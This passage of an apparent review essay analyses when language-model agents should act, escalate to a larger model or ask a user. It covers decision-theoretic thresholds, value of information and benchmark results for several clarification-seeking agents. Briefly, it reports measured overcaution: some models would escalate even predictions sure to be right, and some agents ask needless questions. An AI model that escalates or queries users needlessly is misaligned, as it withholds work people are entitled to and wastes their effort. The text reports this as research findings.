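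Shaikh published three predictions before running any real model. One was that escalating partway through an answer would beat other ways of choosing between the models at equal cost. The test supports this against waiting for finished answers, but it did not include a router, which picks a model before either has started. Another was that the estimate would get better at separating successes from failures as the answer progressed, and it did. The probability that it rated a success above a failure rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end. The third was that the advantage in accuracy would shrink as calibration worsened, which Shaikh did not test on real models. The test also used a constant threshold, so it does not show whether the full calculation improves results enough to justify the extra work.

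The results also show that the formula is wrong to treat the helper as equally reliable on every task. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed. An agent that will probably fail should therefore set q closer to 56%, which will make it escalate less readily. If the agent is unsure what a person meant, escalating to a larger model cannot replace asking that person, because the larger model reads the same ambiguous instruction.

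### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer drops the assumption that the helper is equally reliable on every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system that can either make a prediction or pass the case to an expert. The total loss is the system's loss on the cases it keeps plus the expert's loss on the cases it passes along. If the expert is free and all errors are equally bad, the system should defer whenever the expert is more likely than the system to be right. A case the system is unsure about may therefore be worth keeping if the expert does even worse on cases of that kind.

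This loss is hard to train on directly because it jumps when a case crosses a decision boundary, so it gives no indication of which small adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss that treats "defer" as an extra class. They proved that the replacement is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule for the original loss. This also solved an open problem for rejection with more than two classes.

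Later work considers more experts and additional fees. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) limits how often the system may query experts during training. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system weighs fees when choosing an expert and what extra information to buy for that expert. These methods suit a company with thousands of past cases that show how its experts decided, but an agent that receives an ambiguous instruction from a new user has no such history.

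### What miscalibration does to the choice

Chow's rule can tolerate some error in the agent's belief. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that all that matters is which side of the threshold the belief falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, beliefs of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. An agent that searches can tolerate less error, because each new belief builds on the last and so carries forward any mistake in the starting belief.

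DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that if an agent's probabilities are all too high or too low by the same amount, its expected loss grows with that amount. With the fee at 6 and the error loss at 100, an agent that overstates its probabilities by 0.1 will act whenever the true probability is at least 0.84. Its expected loss can then reach 16, whereas asking would have limited it to 6. An agent that understates them by 0.1 will always ask, but a needless question wastes at most the fee of 6. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous than underconfidence when errors are much worse than questions.

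Shaikh gives a bound for errors of any pattern. At the threshold in the closed-form rule,

average excess loss ≤ L × average gap between the estimated and the true belief

The agent chooses wrongly only when its estimate and the true belief fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The excess loss is then L times the distance from the true belief to the threshold, which is at most the distance from the true belief to the estimate. If the agent's beliefs are off by 0.05 on average and an error loses 100, miscalibration adds at most 5 to the average loss. At any other threshold, the bound needs another term because acting and escalating are not equally good there.

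Shaikh concludes that improving calibration matters more than improving the decision rule. The bound doesn't establish this, since it only limits one source of loss. In the main simulation the agent's beliefs were exactly right, yet with errors included, the closed-form rule still lost about 29% more than the best policy. But bad beliefs can also do a lot of harm. In another simulation, Shaikh made some of the small model's failures look just like successes. When 30% of failures were of this kind, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent escalated in 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

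A constant bias is easy to correct by moving the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that one threshold may not be enough when the errors differ between classes. Suppose an agent is overconfident when the evidence points to table A and underconfident when it points to B. A higher threshold prevents some wrong deletions of A but adds needless questions about B. Fumera and colleagues give each class its own threshold. When they classified land in images of an English farming area, this was more accurate than a single threshold for the same share of rejected pixels. But they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy. Since several thresholds can always be set to the same value, separate thresholds could hardly have done worse than a single one in this comparison.

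DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the thresholds that eight language models use. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. By varying this figure, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was over 100%, meaning they would usually escalate even a prediction that was sure to be right. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally cause a large change in the number of escalations.

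The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. The information alone raised the share of cases in which Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but adding longer reasoning raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the information alone, and to 87.1% with longer reasoning as well.

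Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of expected cost brought it close to 100%, even on a type of decision left out of the training. But these prompts stated the accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the rule correctly to it. At a cost ratio of four, it then made the better choice in only 48% to 68% of cases. Chow's rule seems easy to teach, but getting a sound probability to put into it is difficult.

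An agent's growing doubt during a task may not be a reliable signal that it should ask a person. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success when coding agents were 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%. It fell by 46 points on tasks the agent went on to solve and by 38 points on those it failed, so a rule that escalated on falling confidence would have interrupted successful attempts at least as readily as failing ones. Shaikh's estimate did better at a similar job, perhaps because it learned from the outcomes of earlier attempts rather than relying on the model's assessment of itself.

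*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also uses outcomes, but trains the agent to make the estimate itself at each step. The agent already attempts each task several times during training, so collecting the record of successes and failures requires no extra attempts. In the paper's experiments, this training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of how a task would end.

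Without such training, an operator can still correct the scores afterwards. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was too high under all three prompting methods it compared, but still useful for ranking attempts. The operator can therefore use past attempts to find the score at which the success rate was 1 − K/L, and set the threshold there. With a fee K of 6 and an error loss L of 100, the threshold is the score at which 94% of attempts succeeded, even if the agent's stated confidence was 99%.

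## What an answer is worth before it is known

An agent has to decide whether to ask a question without knowing the answer. It can still calculate how much the answer would reduce its expected loss, averaged over the possible answers, and compare that reduction with the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this calculation to the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and the engineer Ronald Howard in 1966.

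Let R(b) be the expected loss at belief b if the agent acts at once and picks the best action. For each possible answer y, let P(y) be its probability and b_y the agent's belief after hearing it. Then

value of information = R(b) − sum over all answers of P(y) × R(b_y)

If an answer would reveal the truth, its value before it is known is called the expected value of perfect information. If the answer would only be evidence, like the result of a lookup, its value is called the expected value of sample information. Asking is better than acting at once if this value exceeds the fee for asking.

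In the earlier example of the two customer tables, suppose the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the person meant A. Acting at once then has an expected loss of 20. A person who always answers correctly would reduce that loss to 0, so the answer is worth 20, and at a fee of 6 asking beats acting by 14. No evidence can be worth more than a correct answer, so the agent should also refuse any search with a fee above 20, however good the records are.

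We can get the same figure by considering only the cases in which the answer changes the agent's choice. Without an answer, the agent would delete A. If the person says A, which has probability 0.8, the agent still deletes A and the answer saves nothing. If the person says B, which has probability 0.2, the answer prevents a loss of 100. The expected saving is therefore 0.2 × 100 = 20.

With this belief, one lookup is worth exactly 0 because neither result would give the agent a reason to switch from deleting A to deleting B. A result pointing to A makes the agent more confident in deleting A, while a result pointing to B returns the odds to even, where the two deletions are equally good. If the agent starts at even odds, the same lookup is worth 30 because the agent would follow whatever it showed.

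The value of an answer also depends on what else the agent could do. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two uncertain options. The first pays 1.5 or −1.5, the second pays 0.25 or 1.75, and each outcome has a probability of one half. With only these two, the agent would take the second. Learning what the second pays is worth nothing, because even 0.25 beats the first option's average of 0, while learning what the first pays is worth 0.25. If the agent also has a third option that pays 1 for certain, learning what the second pays is worth 0.375, more than learning about the first, because the agent can take the third option if the second pays only 0.25.

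### Good's theorem

Free information never has a negative value, under conditions that the statistician I. J. Good relied on in a short proof in 1967. An agent that hears an answer can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, which leaves its expected loss unchanged. If it instead picks the best action for each answer, it does at least as well in every case, and so on average:

average over answers of the lowest loss ≤ lowest average loss from any one action

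The left side is the expected loss of an agent that chooses after hearing the answer, and the right side is the expected loss of one that chooses before hearing it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the answer, as with the single lookup. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note written in the 1920s and published long after his death, contains a version of the result that predates Good's proof.

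Besides a fee of zero, the theorem requires that getting the information not disturb the thing in question, as Skyrms points out. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. An agent that renames a table to see which programs break is running the same kind of test.

The agent must also update its belief correctly, choose the best action afterwards, and know that it will do both. Suppose the records are worthless, so each lookup is equally likely to point to either table, but the agent treats them as right 80% of the time. It starts with a justified belief of 0.8 in A and makes two lookups, which add no loss of their own. A quarter of the time both point to B, and the agent deletes B, with a true expected loss of 80. Its average loss rises from 20 to 35.

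Other exceptions are more philosophical. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader would rather choose a crime novel without first learning who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the book. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good a sign it is. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a second, smaller prize alone. An evidential decision theorist leaves the smaller prize. Skyrms notes that such a theorist would also refuse a free look into the box, because anyone who looks will then take both, which is a sign that the box is empty.

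None of this matters much for the two tables. Good's theorem applies there, and the remaining difficulty is that lookups aren't free.

### Two worthless lookups worth 9.6

When the agent has a belief of 0.8 in A, any single lookup is worth 0, but two together are worth 9.6. With probability 0.16, both point to B and raise the agent's belief in B to 0.8. The agent then deletes B, with an expected loss of 20 instead of the 80 expected from deleting A. The expected saving is therefore 0.16 × 60 = 9.6.

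If the agent commits to a number of lookups in advance, the values are:

| Lookups | Value | Total expected loss, including lookups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 18.0 | 10.0 |

Every odd-numbered lookup adds nothing, because it can at most bring the odds back to even. The agent therefore cannot value a search by adding up the values of its separate lookups. Such a sum can be too high as well as too low. Hearing the person's answer once is worth 20, and hearing it twice is still worth 20.

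A one-step rule fails here because it values the next piece of information as if the agent had to act immediately afterward. At a belief of 0.8, the expected loss under this rule is 20 for acting, 21 for one lookup, and 6 for asking, so the agent asks at once. If there is nobody to ask, it deletes A and accepts an expected loss of 20, although searching until one table leads by 3 would reduce that to 5.38.

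When a person is available, the one-step rule's fault is much harder to see, because asking at once has an expected loss only 0.76 higher than the best plan, which searches first. But the one-step agent asks every time, while the best plan asks in fewer than half of cases. The rule still fails if it allows for asking after the lookup, because one lookup followed by the better of acting and asking has an expected loss of 6.92.

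Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues when stopping would be best. It often stops too early, though, because it may take more than one piece of evidence to change the agent's decision. They also prove that stopping is best if the rule would stop now and at every belief that further evidence could lead to. The two tables don't meet this condition at 0.8, because a lookup that points to B leads to even odds, where another lookup is clearly worthwhile.

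Under the best plan, the average number of lookups is never more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a lookup. Here that limit is 20, and the actual average is 3.85. A single search can still run past 20 lookups without the agent having made a mistake, because the limit applies only to the average.

### When a little information is worth nothing

The worthless lookup is an instance of something more general. Let r be the probability that a lookup points to the right table. At r = 0.5, a lookup carries no information. At a belief of 0.8, its value is

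0 if r is 0.8 or less

100 × (r − 0.8) if r is above 0.8

So improving the records from useless to 80% reliable adds nothing to the value of one lookup, and each further percentage point adds 1. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern is common. Under their conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero, so if information is ever worth anything, its marginal value must rise over some range.

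Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the theorem's conditions. The original theorem assumes finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible results. The probabilities of the results must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. With almost no information, the best action after any result must stay close to one that was best with none. Under these conditions, a buyer's demand for information jumps from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls.

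The last condition fails when the decision-maker starts out indifferent. At even odds, a lookup is worth 100 × (r − 0.5), so records only slightly more reliable than chance still have some value. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information alone that makes the first small amount worthless to every decision-maker. When the paper's measure of the information is above zero, a little of it is worth having for at least one decision-maker.

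Much also depends on what counts as "a little". In some economic models, the amount of information is the number of observations, and in several of these its value rises steeply at first and then levels off. Chade and Schlee warn against generalising from these models, and construct a case with normally distributed noise in which each further observation is worth more than the last.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures an amount of information by how far it moves the decision-maker's belief on average. If the decision-maker gets the most useful kind of information for each amount, the first small amount always has a positive marginal value, and the marginal value never rises as the amount grows. If the decision-maker gets the least useful kind, the first small amount is worthless from almost any starting belief.

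One-step rules are safer with searches that rarely succeed but are decisive when they do than with searches that build up a case gradually. In the example, suppose a search of old messages has a 10% chance of finding a note that settles which table the person meant, and otherwise finds nothing. The chance of finding the note is the same whichever table it names. At a belief of 0.8, this search is worth 10% of 20, or 2, so even an agent with a one-step rule would give up 1 to run it. An ordinary lookup is far more likely to produce evidence, but that evidence never settles the matter alone.

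### Removing uncertainty without avoiding a loss

A common alternative to all this is to choose whichever question removes the most uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which for a set of probabilities p is

entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. A question's information gain is how much its answer reduces entropy on average.

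Suppose the agent is now sure that the person meant table A, and is considering asking which of eight colleagues created it. All eight are equally likely, so the answer would remove 3 bits of uncertainty. But the agent would delete the table no matter who created it, so the answer is worth 0.

The other question is whether the payroll program still reads from the table. The agent puts the probability at 2%. If it does, deleting the table loses 1,000. Leaving the table alone loses 30 either way. Without an answer, the agent would delete the table, because the expected loss of 20 is less than 30. With an answer, it deletes the table safely 98% of the time and leaves it alone otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.6. The answer removes only 0.14 bits of uncertainty but is worth 19.4, more than three times the fee of 6.

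Measuring entropy only over relevant facts would give the first question no value, since nobody needed to know who created the table. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises information gain because it can favour questions with no bearing on the task. But the restricted measure would still ignore the size of the losses. If the wrong deletion lost 10 instead of 1,000, the payroll question would still remove 0.14 bits, but it would be worth nothing because the agent would delete the table whatever the answer.

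Information gain can measure progress that a one-step value misses. At a belief of 0.8, an ordinary lookup removes 0.18 bits of entropy on average, but the one-step rule gives it no value. The bits from successive lookups also add up to the total information gained, whereas the lookups' separate values don't add up to their combined value. However, information gain doesn't provide a stopping point. The tenth lookup still removes some entropy, and the agent can't use the measure to decide whether that is worth a loss of 1.

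### The cost of working out whether to ask

The discussion so far has ignored the time and computing power that the calculation itself takes. An agent that considers five questions with three possible answers each has to find its best action in 15 imagined cases to look one step ahead, and in 225 to look two steps ahead. This leaves less time and computing power for lookups.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this problem, called rational metareasoning, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It treats each piece of thinking as an action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the computing used. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and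 act.

The definition is hard to use because "continues optimally" means the agent would have to plan all its later thinking to value the next thought. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the exact value as generally intractable. Calculating it would also take computation, and the agent could try to work out whether that computation was worthwhile, and so on without end. Something has to stop this regress, usually a simple rule that somebody set beforehand.

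A simple rule can also be the better choice. At a belief of 0.8 and a fee of 6, the option to ask saves only 0.14 for an agent that searches well. If the effort of working out when to ask outweighs that saving, the agent is better off leaving the person out of its calculations.

Russell and Wefald used a one-step rule in their program for the board game Othello. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they call the assumption behind the rule "untenable in general", but their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time. It examined significantly fewer positions than its opponent, and both programs evaluated positions in the same way. A rule with a known fault can evidently still do well if it takes little computation and suits the problem.

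One remedy is to look further ahead. Another is to value lookups in blocks, by checking whether any fixed number of them would be worth its total cost, and to repeat the check after each result. These are the results for the two tables from a belief of 0.8, with no person to ask and with the thinking itself free:

| Rule | Stops at a lead of | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1 (acts at once) | 20 |
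| Two steps ahead | 2 | 7.82 |
| Fixed blocks, checked after each lookup | 2 | 7.82 |
| Three or more steps ahead | 3 | 5.38 |

Valuing lookups in blocks removes most of the damage, but the agent still stops one step too early. At a lead of 2, no block of fixed size is worthwhile, because the calculation counts every lookup against the block even though the agent could stop partway through. Looking three steps ahead is enough to find the best plan here. With weaker evidence, the agent would have to look further ahead, since it would need more lookups to change its mind.

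Hay and colleagues developed a more flexible version of the block method, called the blinkered policy. It allows for any number of further computations, and for stopping partway, but considers only one option's computations at a time. They tested it on a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates, where the agent could simulate any option before choosing, with a penalty for each simulation. The blinkered policy clearly outperformed the other policies in the comparison. The one-step rule soon stopped improving because it reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice. However, the blinkered policy relies on each computation being informative about only one option, but a lookup that counts for table A also counts against table B.

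They also tried blocks in Go. Exact probabilities weren't available, so they calculated an upper limit on what a block of simulated games could be worth. Their program used this limit to choose which first move to simulate, stopped when the limit fell below a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the program's standard version.

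For a problem as regular as the two tables, a developer can work out the stopping leads for each fee in advance and store them, so the agent only has to make a comparison that takes almost no computation. This is harder for an agent that meets a new kind of question in every conversation. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both have a language model estimate the values during the task, and both methods look only one step ahead.

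## Language-model agents built to weigh a question

To compare asking with acting, an agent needs probabilities, possible answers and stakes. For an open-ended request, the language model itself is usually the only source of the first two. Several research groups have built agents that rely on the model for both, and their results show how much of the theory still holds when the model estimates its own probabilities.

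### One turn of the calculation

Dong and colleagues give a model a list of things the user might want and prompt it to estimate the probability of each. The model then proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and predicts how a user with each intention would reply. The agent combines these predictions with the initial probabilities to calculate how likely each answer is. It then adds each possible answer to the conversation, prompts the model for new probabilities, and calculates the value of each question minus a penalty for asking. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts a new turn with the real answer; otherwise, it stops asking and commits to a decision.

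Suppose the task is a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues count gains instead of losses, and a correct diagnosis gains 10. The model gives irritable bowel syndrome a probability of 0.5, constipation 0.3 and appendicitis 0.2, so committing now has an expected gain of 5. The model could ask whether the pain is on the lower right, and it predicts that patients with appendicitis would say yes and all others would say no. A yes, with probability 0.2, would make the diagnosis certain. A no would raise irritable bowel syndrome to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The expected gain after the answer is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 7, which is 2 more than committing now, or 1.95 more after a penalty of 0.05 for asking. If a correct diagnosis gained only 1, the same question would be worth 0.2 before the penalty.

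The 0.625 comes from Bayes' rule, but the method uses whatever probability the model outputs. If the model output 0.7 after a no, the question would appear to be worth 2.6. Correct updates must average out to the original belief, but the method does not enforce this.

### Results against tuned rules

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct answer gained 1. In a medical version with 15 diseases, a correct diagnosis gained 10. In the third task, the agent saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new ones the user would choose. In the fourth, the agent shopped in an online shop, using instructions from which the researchers had removed details.

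The researchers compared their method with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to ask, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used the best result for the comparison. They report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 points.

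That largest gain comes from a series of tests with Gemini on the animal and medical games combined:

| Question fee | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The scores are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, which could reach 20 at most, so 1.36 is a modest gain. The paper's appendix reports a smaller gain for the same model, games and fee, with 4.05 for the method and 3.79 for the best alternative. The 18 successes also include some cases where the method scored slightly below an alternative. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a fee of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 on the two games, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40.

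The method's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a separate threshold for each task. Two games show why a single threshold does badly. With a fee of 0.05, an agent that waited for 90% confidence asked 17 questions about an animal it could have named after eight. In the medical game, the agent with the same threshold stopped after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent asked eight questions about the animal and 13 about the patient, whom it diagnosed correctly.

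Raising the fee did not always reduce the number of questions by much. When the fee rose from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1's questions fell from 11.8 to 11.5 per animal game, but from 1.5 to 0.8 in the flight task.

### Acting first and being corrected

These calculations treat the agent's action as the end of the matter, but a person who receives the wrong result can often say so. Let C be the total cost of a correction, including the trouble of receiving a wrong result first. If a correction always reveals what the person meant, Chow's rule applies with C in place of the loss from an error. With a belief of p in its best guess and a question fee of K, the agent should act first when

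p > 1 − K/C

If the agent can restore a deleted table, so that C is 10, and the fee is 6, the threshold is 0.4. The more likely of two guesses always has a probability above 0.4, so the agent should never ask.

The result depends heavily on how often the person notices the mistake. If an unnoticed wrong deletion loses 100 and the person notices 90% of the time, a wrong deletion loses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.68. If the person notices half the time, it rises to 0.89.

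Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an agent called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. REVOIR lists several guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It values a question much as Dong and colleagues' method does. When the user can reply to a wrong result, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of its most likely guess.

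The first test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model played the user, with one meaning in mind, and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one setup the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and its most generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions when its answer was final. When corrections were possible, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its score stayed about the same (0.553 without corrections and 0.562 with them). ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a short thought and then picks an action without calculating probabilities, went from 3.8 questions to 4.5, plus 0.6 corrections, although its prompt included a note that it could now commit sooner. ReAct scored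 0.568 with corrections, so REVOIR saved the user effort here but was not more accurate.

When answers were final, a ReAct agent that drew 20 samples at each step and chose among them scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any setting, but it used more than three times as many tokens as the REVOIR setting that used the most.

More reasoning did not make ordinary agents ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the ReAct agent with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked for very little clarification, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment measured only questions and scores, not the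 content of the reasoning. All three models are small and cheap, so larger ones may behave differently.

With a higher reasoning setting and no chance to ask questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored every interactive method by listing the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalise long answers. Covering every interpretation is often sensible when the output is text, but an agent that is unsure which of two tables to delete can't safely delete both.

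### Better beliefs or a better rule

REVOIR's largest gain came in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the competing agents could ask at any point. These are the results for users whom the agents had not met in training or in examples:

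| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, with examples | 48.0–50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
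| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR beat the agent fine-tuned for this task by 13 percentage points while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The gap was 15 points for users whose profiles were in both REVOIR's examples and that agent's training data.

The decision rule does not explain all of REVOIR's gains. Every version used the same rule, but the one that guessed at whole profiles and had no examples to learn from did no better than ReAct. REVOIR improved by about 15 points when it kept a separate probability for each preference, and by a similar amount when its prompt included other users' profiles. Both changes improve the beliefs that go into the rule. A whole-profile guess can be right about milk and wrong about everything else, which a single weight for the whole profile cannot represent.

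Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, try to avoid asking the model for probabilities. They distinguish uncertainty about what the user has specified from the model's uncertainty about its own output. A model may be sure of its output when the request is ambiguous, or unsure when the request is clear. Their system, SAGE-Agent, estimates uncertainty about the request from its tool definitions, which list the settings each tool needs and often the allowed values.

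SAGE-Agent scores each setting in a tool call as 1 if the request fixes it, or 1/n if n values are still possible, and multiplies the scores to get its certainty in the call. If a deletion tool needs a table name with two candidates and a yes-or-no choice about backups, and the request settles neither, the certainty is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An answer about the table would raise it to 1/2. The tool definitions can also make a question unnecessary. If a user wants to call "Alex from work" and only one of two contacts named Alex has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex the user means.

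The separation is incomplete because a language model still decides which settings the request determines. If the model chooses table A without noticing that table B also fits, the certainty is 1 and the agent doesn't ask a question. The equal split also ignores anything that makes one value more likely than another, such as earlier conversations.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on requests about documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o, it made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.4 questions per task. A ReAct agent that also had the tool definitions in its prompt scored 55.7% with 2.6 questions, and a plain ReAct agent scored 42.9% with 2.7. The paper's headline gain of 7% to 39% is relative and amounts to 4 to 17 percentage points. When the request left nothing out, SAGE-Agent still asked about one unnecessary question per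 task, about half as many as the other agents.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* separates the two kinds of uncertainty using only a prompt that has the model rate its confidence in the next action and, separately, its uncertainty about the request. This works for tools without tidy lists of settings, but it again relies on the model's own estimates.

When Dong and colleagues checked their models' estimates against outcomes, the stated probability of the top guess was reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. This check covers only the top guess, but the value of a question also depends on the other probabilities and on how they would all change after each answer.

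### Training a model to ask informative questions

Deng and colleagues moved the calculation into training. They trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to watch another agent at work. After each tool call, the small model either stays silent or asks the user a question. Its reward is

average log-probability of the user's true goal after the answer − the same average before the question

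The average is over the tokens in a written description of the goal, and asking nothing gives a reward of 0. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking about the payment method raised the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. Asking the customer only to confirm the exchange gave a reward of −0.05.

The researchers trained the model on retail tasks from τ-bench and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The model asked 1.2 questions per task, and each task took 0.3 extra steps. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or fewer than three extra successes per agent.

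Most of these agents' failures also had causes other than missing information. The agent built on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 18.0% of tasks when the simulated user stated everything at the start, compared with 15.4% when the user was vague and nobody asked. The trained model raised the rate with vague users to 17.8%, nearly all of the improvement available. Timing was a further weakness, because the model can speak only after a tool call. In one case, a customer set a $600 limit without making clear what it covered, and the model asked about it only after the agent had bought the upgrade.

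Liu and Gottron, in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, describe a method for training a model to judge when to stop asking questions. The method automatically labels existing examples by whether the information gathered so far is sufficient, then trains the model on them. They demonstrate it on simulated medical conversations, where models without this training often stop too early or too late.

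### Simulated users

Language models played the users in all of these tests, and a model may be more cooperative than a person. In Deng and colleagues' training, the first simulated user responded to vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add, by revealing the next part of its goal. The model being trained soon asked little else. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user that answered such questions with "No, that's all," but they still used the cooperative one for the final tests.

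Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did the most to check their simulation. People read 89 of the conversations from the user's side and agreed with the simulated user in 72 about whether the last answer was satisfactory. People rejected only eight of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected. In six of the disagreements, people were happy with an answer that conflicted with what they were supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore let more mistakes pass than the simulation does, which would make acting first riskier than REVOIR's results imply.

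They also tested an inattentive user, who answered a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but its final answers still scored highest among the methods tested. A user who gives wrong answers would be a harder test. None of these experiments included real users with tasks of their own.

### Fees, stakes and short lookahead

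Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. But the experimenters still had to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten animals and that a question carries a penalty of 0.05. These values determine the result, though they are easier to discuss than a confidence threshold because they describe consequences.

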